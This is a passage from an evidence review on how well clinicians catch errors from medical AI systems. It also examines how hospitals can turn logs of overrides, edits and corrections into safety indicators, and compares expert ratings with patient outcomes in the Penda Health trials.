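The simplest explanation for why these results differ is that the sepsis doses were extreme, while the wrong suggestions in the other experiments were often plausible. Intensive care physicians have a good idea of what a dangerous dose looks like, but radiologists have no such clear limit when they must decide between two neighbouring categories of suspicion. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using only extreme doses could have made physicians look better at stopping unsafe advice than they are.

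Whether clinicians accept a wrong recommendation may depend as much on the effort needed to check it as on the size of the error. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that a doctor can quickly inspect a spot that an AI has marked, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites research in which users deferred more to an AI when its output was harder to verify.

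This explanation has better support than most of the others, partly because it also fits the way doctors remove invented statements from drafts but leave in wrong expansions of abbreviations. But the evidence comes mainly from comparing different experiments. A direct test would give physicians the same patient with slightly, moderately and extremely wrong doses, and measure how wrong a dose had to be before they objected.

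### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

All of the physicians in the sepsis simulation chose a dose before they saw the AI's. Having their own dose to compare with the AI's may have helped them reject the unsafe ones, but the simulation can't show whether it did, because nobody saw the AI's dose first. Schlicker and colleagues tested both orders with heart sounds, and participants who answered first rejected fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw the AI's answer first.

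A larger trial found no clear advantage for either order. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group that saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine percentage points. The researchers planted no errors and the AI was usually right, so the trial provides little evidence about how to resist wrong advice. However, physicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they consulted the AI.

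Everett and colleagues also found a problem with using AI as a second opinion. In 58 cases, they checked whether all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis. They did in 48% of the cases where the physician had answered first, but in only 3% of those where the AI had. The physician's answers seem to have influenced the AI. If the physician is wrong, such an AI may repeat her mistake, which would give her another reason to believe it. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives her answer.

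Deciding first is therefore a sensible habit with little evidence behind it as protection against wrong advice.

### Rare errors and fading attention

People who monitor a reliable machine tend to become less attentive, an effect researchers call a vigilance decrement. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that if an AI rarely makes errors, clinicians may become less vigilant over time and miss the few it makes.

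*Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) describes the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco in 2013. The pilots relied on an automatic system to control the aircraft's speed and didn't realise that they had set it up wrongly, so the aircraft became too slow to stay in the air. A warning light on a hospital monitor may be easier to notice than a gradual loss of speed, but a clinician who has approved hundreds of correct outputs is in a similar position to those pilots.

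The experiments described here can't show how large this effect is in medicine, because the errors they showed participants were far too common. A third of the sepsis recommendations were unsafe, half of the aneurysm scans had a false mark, and half of the suggestions in Qazi and colleagues' faulty group were wrong. Participants may have become suspicious after a few errors, in which case detection rates in practice would be lower. The share of sick patients can also change a clinician's judgement. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that a radiologist may unconsciously change her threshold for flagging a scan when her list contains more cancers than usual.

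Evidence from other kinds of work gives good reason to worry about fading attention, but how much it affects clinical monitoring remains uncertain. Short experiments are less able to detect it than the other causes, because a physician who treats six simulated patients in an hour has hardly had time to become complacent.

### Time pressure

AHRQ also warns that people rely too heavily on automation when they are short of time or have a heavy workload. Hospitals often introduce AI to save time, but clinicians save less if they check every output thoroughly. The sepsis physicians had no time limit, which is another reason to expect lower detection rates on a busy ward.

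But working faster doesn't always mean accepting more errors. In Kim and colleagues' study, very experienced radiologists took 118 seconds per scan with the AI and 154 without it, yet its false marks didn't make them more likely to suspect an aneurysm. The busy breast radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed usually dismissed the AI's marks after a glance. Hurried clinicians may rely on their past experience with a system, accepting its output if they trust it and rejecting it if the system has given many false alarms. None of these studies varied the time available, so their evidence about the effect of time pressure is indirect.

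### Fluent wording

A language model can describe a wrong diagnosis as confidently as a correct one, so a physician may get no sign that the model has reached the limit of its competence. Ong and colleagues contrast this with automatic landing systems, which have specified limits for crosswinds and other conditions, so pilots know when they must not use them.

In the studies it reviewed, *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct test of whether fluent wording makes errors more persuasive. Qazi and colleagues did not compare confident errors with hesitant ones. Fluency can't fully explain why clinicians accept wrong recommendations, since the mammography readers followed suggestions that were little more than a category. A useful experiment would give physicians the same wrong diagnosis in confident prose, in cautious prose and as a bare answer.

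### Explanations

An explanation can in theory show a clinician where the AI's reasoning went wrong, but a favourable rating from clinicians is weak evidence that it helps them to catch errors. Festor and colleagues cite earlier imaging experiments in which explanations did not help physicians to recognise biased models. In their own simulation, physicians rated the usefulness of the explanations at 3.2 out of 4 on average. But Nagendran and colleagues found no link between how useful physicians considered a type of explanation and how much they looked at it.

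The format of an explanation may matter more than whether there is one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answers, with its mistakes left in, in one of three formats: a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

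| What radiologists saw | Cases in which the AI's first diagnosis was wrong | Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis | Radiologists gave the same correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 5 of 20 | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| List of five diagnoses | 7 of 20 | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4 of 20 | 30% | 91–94% |

(The ranges reflect whether the text that came with the diagnosis was itself correct.)

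Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning got 12 percentage points more cases right than those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them identify the model's errors. The table only partly supports this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare answer. The advantage over the bare answer seems to have come from radiologists following correct advice more often and from the advice being correct slightly more often.

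The much worse result for the list of five is less reliable than it seems, because the model made different mistakes in each format, and some may have been harder for any radiologist to spot or more tempting to accept. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list makes doctors less likely to think of a diagnosis that isn't on it. That could be part of the reason, although in three of the seven cases the correct diagnosis was further down the list. Length alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the list had about 209 words and the step-by-step text about 189.

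There is little evidence that explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice, and a badly chosen format may make them less likely to reject it. Explanations may still be useful if they help clinicians accept good advice.

### Experience

Greater experience offered some protection against wrong suggestions in both image-reading experiments. The aneurysm experiment had only three radiologists at each experience level, so one unusually careful or careless person could have changed the result considerably. In the larger mammography experiment, even very experienced readers chose the correct category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

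In the sepsis simulation, senior physicians did not stop significantly more unsafe recommendations than junior ones. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion much more often, in 70% of trials compared with 28%. If these requests count as a safeguard, 94% of unsafe recommendations to juniors and 91% of those to seniors would have been stopped or questioned. A junior doctor who knows when to ask for help may therefore be a good monitor if a senior colleague is available.

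Colleagues can also lead a clinician to accept a wrong recommendation. In one of each physician's two unsafe scenarios, the nurse tried three times, following a script, to talk the physician out of stopping the AI. Two physicians, both junior, gave in and accepted a dose they had intended to stop. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 38 such conversations, but an experiment that tests doctors alone would not show the effect of this pressure.

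### Loss of skill after long use

Clinicians may become worse at their job if an AI does part of it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the 648 they performed without AI in the three months afterwards.

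Ong and colleagues think the decline may reflect dependency on the AI. That is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* rightly points out that the researchers did not assign procedures at random. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may already have been falling. The decline remained after adjusting for known differences, but unknown differences could still explain it. Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may have been less attentive without it rather than less skilled, and nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

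The finding also isn't a direct measure of whether doctors reject wrong advice. It is more relevant to omissions, because an endoscopist has to find for herself any growth that the AI fails to mark. Ong and colleagues worry that doctors who train with AI from the start will never acquire some of the skills that today's experts could lose.

AHRQ raises a similar concern about note-writing tools. People remember information better when they produce it themselves, so a doctor who lets software write her notes may remember less about the patient and be less able to notice what the software left out.

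### Is clinicians' vigilance a strong enough safeguard?

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that human vigilance is too unreliable to ensure that clinicians use AI safely. They suggest designing systems to make vigilance more effective. The experiments on mammograms and language models support their view, since many qualified doctors followed wrong advice that they were free to reject.

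The sepsis simulation is the best evidence that clinicians can resist wrong recommendations. Physicians who had their own opinion, enough time and access to a senior colleague objected to all but about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations. Doctors' poor performance with ambiguous mammograms is not a reason to dismiss that protection. Susceptibility to wrong advice is also not specific to AI. In an earlier experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), also described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

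Yet an extreme dose is also the error a hospital can most easily block without a doctor, by setting a fixed limit in its prescribing software. Clinicians are most needed for errors that such a limit can't catch, like a plausible diagnosis that doesn't fit the patient. On present evidence, they detect a much smaller share of these errors, and Adler-Milstein and colleagues have the stronger case.

Simply telling clinicians to be more sceptical is unlikely to solve the problem. A doctor who rejected every recommendation would catch all the wrong ones but would make the AI useless. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* shows that excessive doubt can lead to missed cancers. Across 1,760 readings, radiologists who read after an AI missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of these, but it had correctly marked the other 13, and the radiologists dismissed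 the marks.

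## How does a record of expert monitoring become a safety indicator?

A hospital has to make several choices to turn a log of clinicians' interventions into a safety indicator, and each can change the figure as much as a real change in the AI would. If the hospital changes how it defines the indicator halfway through the year, the figure may improve even though the AI has not become safer.

### From a correction to an indicator

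In a hypothetical clinic, a chatbot interviews patients before their appointments while a physician watches, as in the Boston pilot. In one month, patients start 400 conversations and the physicians correct the chatbot 36 times.

The imaginary clinic first has to define what counts as a correction. The form Brodeur and colleagues gave the Boston supervisors covered only interruptions, so a clinic that copied it would have no regular record of errors corrected after the chat. Suppose the imaginary clinic counts anything the supervisor says, during the chat or right after it, to replace a false statement or add something the chatbot should have asked or said. An answer to a patient's question about parking, for example, wouldn't count.

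The clinic then needs a denominator, which here is the number of conversations. Thirty-six corrections in 400 conversations is a rate of 9 per 100, but if those corrections fell in 28 conversations, only 7% of conversations needed correcting. The first figure is better for tracking the chatbot's errors, and the second for telling patients how likely they are to encounter one. For both, the denominator should include conversations that broke off early, because some may have ended when something went wrong.

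The clinic also needs to separate trivial corrections from serious ones. It could use the 0-to-5 scale of potential harm from the note-drafting pilot at Davis, for which Taylor and colleagues give examples:

| Grade | Example from the Davis pilot |
|---|---|
| 1 | The draft included an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's ability to use a computer |
| 2 | The draft reported the results of an electrocardiogram as those of an echocardiogram |
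| 3 | The draft wrongly stated that the patient was taking methadone |
| 4 | The draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes |
| 5 | The draft wrongly told the patient to continue the current dose of metformin |

Grading errors by potential harm keeps luck from affecting the measure, since an error gets the same grade whether or not it hurt anyone. The grades are still subjective, and Taylor and colleagues advise other hospitals to calibrate the scale locally. The imaginary clinic could have two physicians grade each correction independently.

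Suppose six of the 36 corrections receive a grade of 4 or 5. The clinic should separately report the resulting rate of 1.5 serious corrections per 100 conversations. Taylor and colleagues also combined the grades into a quality score, but a combined score can rank a more dangerous note higher. Each of four error types contributes 1 − (0.2 × severity) points, so a perfect note scores 4. A note with a single grade 5 error, which could cause serious and imminent harm, scores 3.0, while a note with three types of error, all of grade 2, scores 2.8.

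A month is a convenient time window, but the clinic should start a new series whenever the developer changes the model, as Google did halfway through the Boston study. It should also choose subgroups in advance. Suppose two of the six serious corrections came from 300 conversations with patients under 65, and four from 100 conversations with older patients. The rates are 0.7 and 4 per 100 conversations. Six events are too few to establish whether the chatbot does worse with older patients, but the difference is worth following. If it is real, the overall rate can change just because the mix of patients does. If older patients went from a quarter of the conversations to half, the rate would rise from 1.5 to 2.3 per 100 without the chatbot getting worse for either group.

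Finally, the clinic sets a threshold. It might review the chatbot if serious corrections exceed 3 per 100 in a month, or after any grade 5 correction. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recommends a separate, stricter threshold for cases that could involve serious harm. It also advises hospitals to treat a result as inconclusive if its margin of error spans the threshold.

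A lower limit is just as useful. If the true rate were still 1.5 per 100, a month of 400 conversations with no serious corrections would occur by chance only about once in 400 months. Such a month could mean that the chatbot has improved or that the supervisors have stopped paying attention.

### The main candidates

A hospital has to make the same decisions for every other indicator it takes from expert monitoring. In the table, *p* is the AI error rate, *d* the clinicians' detection rate and *f* their false rejection rate.

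| Indicator | Definition | Finding that motivates it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-stop rate | Conversations stopped under preset criteria ÷ conversations supervised | Boston supervisors stopped none of 100 conversations |
| Correction rate by severity | Corrections of a given grade ÷ outputs reviewed | Davis physicians found errors of grade 4 or 5 in 5.3% of the drafts they assessed |
| Override rate | Recommendations not followed ÷ recommendations shown, or *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f* | Physicians in the sepsis simulation stopped 83% of unsafe doses, but also 29% of safe ones |
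| Edit rate | Words added, replaced or deleted ÷ words in the signed note | Davis physicians left 14.9% of drafts entirely unedited |
| Agreement rate | Cases in which the reviewer agrees with the AI's decision ÷ cases reviewed | Utah physicians agreed with 91% of recommended renewals |
| Share of escalations judged appropriate | Escalations the reviewer considers necessary ÷ escalations reviewed | Utah physicians thought 31% of escalations overly cautious |
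| Residual error rate | Wrong outputs that pass review ÷ all outputs, or *p*(1 − *d*) | Twenty errors stayed in 58 AI-drafted discharge documents after doctors reviewed them |
| Time to detection | Time from an error, or the start of a decline, until someone recognises it | Most participants in the heart-sound experiment did not mention the AI's decline, even when asked about changes |

The safety-stop rate is the easiest indicator to define, but it is usually the least informative because it will often be zero. A stop can alert a hospital to a problem, but stops are usually too rare to show a trend. Corrections are more frequent, so they give the hospital more data.

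The supplier of the Davis tool calculated the edit rate by dividing the number of changed words by the length of the final note. A physician who deletes 100 words from a 300-word draft and leaves the rest alone therefore has an edit rate of 50%. Wordy drafts will look inaccurate if the physicians reading them prefer short notes.

The share of escalations judged appropriate needs a second measure alongside it, because an AI could raise this share by handing over only the most obvious cases and wrongly deciding the rest itself. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* therefore proposes also counting failures to escalate. Their rate would be the number of cases the AI should have handed over but didn't, divided by all the cases it decided alone. To measure it, physicians have to review cases that nobody flagged.

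The denominator of the residual error rate matters most when the checks block many outputs. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* describes a small pilot in which experts examined 30 outputs that had passed a set of automatic rules. Five of them, or 17%, still contained errors of clinical reasoning. If the rules had blocked as many outputs as they allowed, the residual error rate would be half as high when calculated as a share of all outputs instead of only those that passed.

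Time to detection is misleading if a hospital leaves out the errors that clinicians never noticed. Suppose an audit finds ten errors in last month's notes. Clinicians had already noticed five of them, after one, two, two, three and ten days. The median delay for those five is two days, but clinicians took ten days to notice half of all the errors.

### Two systems with the same override rate

Hospital software can log the override rate automatically, but the rate depends on the clinicians as well as the AI. Suppose a hospital looks at 1,000 recommendations in January and another 1,000 in June. In January, *p* is 5%, *d* is 80% and *f* is 2%. By June, the AI's error rate has doubled and the clinicians catch half the share of errors they did in January, so *p* is 10% and *d* is 40%, while *f* is almost unchanged at 2.1%.

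| Per 1,000 recommendations | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 40 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 19 | 19 |
| **All overrides** | **59 (5.9%)** | **59 (5.9%)** |
| **Errors missed** | **10 (1%)** | **60 (6%)** |

Six times as many errors get past the clinicians in the second month, but the override rate is unchanged and the agreement rate is 94.1% in both months. Having experts check every override wouldn't reveal the increase either, because they would find 40 justified and 19 unjustified overrides each month.

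To tell the two months apart, the hospital needs a separate estimate of *d*. Once experts have established how many overrides were justified, the rest is simple arithmetic:

residual error rate = share of outputs that are caught errors × (1 − *d*) / *d*.

In both months the caught errors are 4% of outputs. With a detection rate of 80%, the formula gives a residual error rate of 1%, and with 40% it gives 6%. If the hospital knows only that *d* is between 60% and 80%, the residual error rate could be from 1% to 2.7%.

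The estimate of *d* can come from seeded errors or a blinded second review. It has to be recent, since using January's estimate in June would have hidden the problem. It should also cover the same kinds of error as the record, because clinicians who remove most invented statements may still overlook most wrong abbreviations.

Amoei and colleagues propose an audit that could give a first estimate, before launch, of the share of an AI's errors that clinicians would catch. Clinicians and the AI separately decide the same cases, and experts judge both against a reference standard. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, only the AI is wrong in 60, only the clinician in 80, and both in 15. Clinicians were right in 60 of the 75 cases that the AI got wrong, so they would catch 80% of its errors if they kept to their own judgement after seeing its answer. That figure is probably too high,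 given how often wrong advice changed clinicians' minds in experiments.

The same audit shows whether the clinician and the AI tend to fail on the same patients. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven of the 1,000 cases (9.5% × 7.5%), but in the example both are wrong in 15. Amoei and colleagues warn hospitals not to aim for maximum agreement, because a clinician and an AI also agree when they make the same mistake. They have not yet tried the audit in a hospital.

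### What an override or an edit may mean

Older, rule-based alerts show how hard override rates are to interpret. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. The paper argues that an override is valuable information, because a clinician has weighed the recommendation against what she knows about the patient and chosen something else. Many people instead take high override rates as proof that the alerts are poor or that clinicians are tired of them.

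That describes a considered override well, but a log would record the breast radiologists' quick dismissals in the same way. Asking clinicians to record a reason would help, if they have time to give a real one.

Clinicians can also be right to override most of a model's alerts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals had adopted. Across 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false, so clinicians who overrode 88% of them might have been right every time. The model also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, which could not appear in the override rate because there was no alert to override.

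An override rate near zero may mean that clinicians accept everything. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that it may equally reflect an accurate model, simple cases, a well-chosen alert threshold or software that gives clinicians no chance to disagree. The review seems right to propose override rates as an indicator worth studying, but only alongside clinical audit and never as a measure of performance on their own.

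Edits are at least as ambiguous. Ear, nose and throat specialists at Davis changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their drafts, compared with 8.3% for family doctors. Yet the specialists gave the top score to all 26 of their drafts that they assessed for quality. Their editing figure comes from only 21 notes, which may not be among those they scored, but it is hard to argue from these results that heavy editing means a bad draft.

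*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians correct errors and restore missing details, but also rewrite drafts to satisfy the norms of their specialty and to support billing or a possible legal defence. Guo and colleagues classified 11.6% of edits as changes of terminology and 7.2% as changes of style. Even if a hospital excluded these edits from its count, it would still not know how many errors remained in the signed notes.

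Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes for signs that physicians have become less vigilant. If the unedited share at Davis rose from 15% to 40% within a few months, someone should read a sample of those notes to see whether the drafts had improved or the physicians had stopped reading them.

### Early signals and late ones

A late indicator records a confirmed error or harm, such as a missed diagnosis, while an early indicator is supposed to change before such events become visible. Hospitals want early indicators, and several published frameworks suggest what to watch.

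The human-oversight framework by Gaube and colleagues has the most detailed list of indicators. One of its examples is an AI that looks for bleeding on head scans. Radiologists correct individual results as they work, and senior radiologists and safety staff look for patterns every week or month, as well as after an incident or a software update. These reviewers would watch for clusters of overrides, changes in the number of alerts, patterns of false positives and false negatives, near-miss reports, unusual processing or reporting times, and requests for technical help.

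Clusters of overrides may be more useful than the overall override rate. If 15 of a week's 20 overrides concern scans from one machine, staff should check that machine even if 20 is a normal total. But overrides won't reveal a cluster of errors that nobody notices. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which staff collect clues until they have enough to justify stepping in. For this to work, the clues have to be available, and someone has to notice them and interpret them correctly. Clues can be ambiguous. For example, a radiologist who reads a scan in half the usual time may be skimming or may have an easy case.

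Other proposals overlap with this list. Aldosari (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, proposes tracking alert volume, override rates, users' response times and patterns of missing data. Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026), in *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, would also break overrides down by user group. They point out that immediate outcomes, such as time to action, are easier to link to an AI than deaths or readmissions, which have many other causes.

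All of these are proposals. Gaube and colleagues checked that people could apply their template in four fields, including air traffic control and insulin delivery, but did not check whether the signals warn of errors. Kirchhoff and colleagues state that their framework has no empirical validation.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides one of the few tests. The study followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch. The systems either estimated the risk of sudden deterioration, sepsis or a later adverse outcome, or supported a diagnosis. Nobody changed the models during that time, but all four became less reliable.

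The decline showed first in calibration, or how well predicted risks match what happens. When a well-calibrated model gives patients a 20% risk, about 20% of them have the event. One measure of calibration is the calibration slope, which is 1 when the predictions are spread correctly and below 1 when high risks are too high and low risks too low. For the deterioration model, the slope fell from 1.01 before launch to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 afterwards. The model's ability to rank patients by risk, measured by the area under the curve, hardly changed at first, going from 0.82 to 0.81, but later fell to 0.78.

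Kopanitsa then compared the decline with signals that hospital computers record anyway. One signal was the share of inputs missing when the model ran, for example because a blood result was not ready. Such signals are available immediately, while confirming what happened to the patient took between one day and eight weeks.

| Signal | Who proposes it | Link with declining calibration in Kopanitsa's study |
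|---|---|---|
| Missing input data | Aldosari | Clear in all four systems |
| Delayed input data | Kopanitsa | Clear in three of four |
| Alerts acknowledged or overridden | Aldosari; Kirchhoff and colleagues | No clear link in the two systems with data |
| Clusters of overrides | Gaube and colleagues | Not tested |
| Response or reporting times | Gaube and colleagues; Aldosari | Not tested |
| Near misses | Gaube and colleagues; *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* | Not tested |

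Overrides and acknowledgements were only weakly linked to declining calibration. They scored −0.07 and −0.06 on a scale where 0 means no link and more negative numbers mean a closer one. Missing data in the same two systems scored −0.42 and −0.38. A clinician who sees one patient at a time can hardly tell that a group of patients with a predicted risk of 20% now has a real risk of 10%. Overrides might still reveal failures that calibration doesn't measure, such as an absurd recommendation.

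Kopanitsa makes a reasonable case for watching technical signals first and using patients' outcomes to confirm a problem later. But the evidence comes from one organisation and shows only an association. The technical signals changed before the decline or alongside it, so they didn't always give advance warning. The study also sets no threshold that another hospital could adopt. Missing data was most closely linked to the decline in the two acute-care systems, where outcomes arrived within two weeks anyway. The link was weaker in the other two, where an early signal would be most valuable because confirmation could take a month or more.

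None of the four systems wrote notes or talked to patients, so we don't know which technical signals would give early warning of problems in a drafting tool or a chatbot. For a risk score, a sudden rise in missing data is a good reason to have clinicians audit that week's outputs immediately, because the missing data alone can't establish whether the outputs were wrong.

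## Do indicators based on expert judgement reflect what happens to patients?

When a physician grades an AI error as seriously harmful, she is estimating the harm it could have caused, and she may never learn what happened to the patient. Many indicators from expert monitoring rest on such estimates. A hospital that welcomes a fall in serious corrections is assuming that fewer patients are being harmed.

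Researchers can test that assumption by comparing experts' ratings of care with the patients' later health. The main test comes from Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. The Penda studies can help to show whether patients do better when experts rate their care more highly. They can't show how well clinicians catch AI errors, because at Penda an AI tool checks the clinicians' decisions.

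### Two studies at Penda's clinics

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for about three years and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the notes as the clinician fills them in. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one, but the clinician makes every decision.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They scored each aspect of care from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

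The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. Its main measure was a patient outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events up to and including death. Research assistants phoned the patients, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted without knowing which group the patient was in.

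| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool | Comparison (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors, 2025 | 35% of visits | 29% | 16% fewer (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment errors, 2025 | 57% of visits | 49% | 13% fewer (7% to 18%) |
| Patients not feeling better after eight days, 2025 | 4.3% | 3.8% | No significant difference |
| Experts' rating of the treatment plan, 2026 | – | – | Odds of a better rating 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34) |
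| Treatment failure within 14 days, 2026 | 2.0% | 2.2% | Adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission, 2026 | 17 patients | 14 patients | Adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

(The error rates for 2025 follow from the reported reductions and the number of visits needed to avert one error.)

In the trial, the experts rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool, but the trial didn't show that patients did better. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher.

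The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. The uneven spread of patients across clinics could explain this. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and only 9% of the others, so a high failure rate there could have made the AI group's raw rate higher. The change of direction is a further reason not to treat the 23% reduction in the adjusted odds as an established benefit.

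### Could the trial have detected a benefit?

The trial could reliably have detected only a very large reduction in treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues planned for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%. If the tool reduces the odds of failure by 23%, a standard calculation suggests that a trial would need about 50,000 patients to have the same chance of detecting the effect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, gives a figure of about 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

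The trial's interval is compatible with a worthwhile benefit, no effect, or a small increase in failures, so the abstract's statement that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure" is too strong. The trial also took place in a network that already audited its clinicians regularly, which probably left less room for improvement, and 14 days is a short time to see the effect of a better diagnosis.

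Even the main outcome depended partly on expert judgement. The panel's list of safety events included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, which are errors in care rather than changes in a patient's health. Deaths and hospital admissions depend less on judgement, but only 31 patients died or were admitted.

### Better care or better notes?

The ratings may exaggerate how much care improved, because the experts judged it from written notes and the tool encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the 2025 study, the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asks about allergies but doesn't record the answer will look worse than one who does both. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32% and where a fuller note would improve the ratings most.

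Fuller notes probably don't explain all of the improvement, since the physicians also found fewer wrong diagnoses and inappropriate medicines. But the trial found no significant change in several specific decisions, including the correct use of antibiotics and the treatment of high blood pressure. These comparisons were small, and the one on antibiotics involved only 315 patients with fever, so it could easily have missed a real improvement.

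The raters were also strict, finding a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool. Yet only about 4% of the patients who answered a call eight days later were not feeling better. UCSF CODEX's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* warns that unusually high baseline error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reported reductions. A less troubling explanation for the gap is that people with colds usually recover whatever the clinician prescribes. In either case, the number of errors is a poor estimate of the number of patients harmed.

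Penda's managers had their own indicator, the share of visits in which the tool's final signal was red. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red signal for treatment and 34% of those that ended with a green one, so the indicator did track their ratings. But Penda told clinicians how they ranked on this measure and coached them to improve it, and some may have learned to write notes that turned the signal green without changing the treatment.

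OpenAI paid for the 2025 study, and several of its employees co-wrote it. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, but two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

### Expected harm and actual harm

An earlier review of Penda's records shows that expected harm can differ widely from observed harm. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians examined 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used a previous version of the tool. The physicians judged the AI's advice potentially harmful in 115 cases. Clinicians had adopted some or all of that advice in 67 of these, but follow-up reviews found no adverse outcomes.

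Finding no harm in 67 cases is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 5%, so the experts were not necessarily wrong to worry. More than two-thirds of the 115 concerns were minor in any case. Similarly, errors remained in the signed documents in the paediatric discharge trial, but none was seriously consequential.

In a larger comparison, from the main Penda trial, a panel reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert. It rated 92% of the AI's advice safe and appropriate, and judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Most of those responses can't have led to a treatment failure within 14 days, because the whole AI group had only 102 failures. An expert can therefore be reasonable in judging a decision unjustified, even if that judgement is a weak predictor of the patient's outcome.

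### How far do experts agree?

Experts often disagree about whether an error occurred. Korom and colleagues had two physicians independently rate 1,387 of the visits. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), people with clinical backgrounds judged AI systems' decisions. The table shows the raters' agreement on kappa or a similar scale (0 is chance, 1 is perfect).

| Study | Raters | Question | Agreement |
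|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Two physicians per visit | Did the clinician make a treatment error? | 0.22 |
| Korom and colleagues | Two physicians per visit | Did the clinician make a diagnostic error? | 0.23 |
| Chen and colleagues | Three per AI decision | Is the AI's final diagnosis acceptable? | 0.63 |
| Chen and colleagues | Three per AI decision | How much harm could the decision do? | 0.23 |
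| Chen and colleagues, pilot | Ten per AI decision | Does the decision contain an error? | 0.28 |
| Chen and colleagues, pilot | Ten per AI decision | Could it do moderate or severe harm? | 0.16 |
| Chen and colleagues, pilot | Ten per AI decision | Is it unacceptable? | 0.04 |

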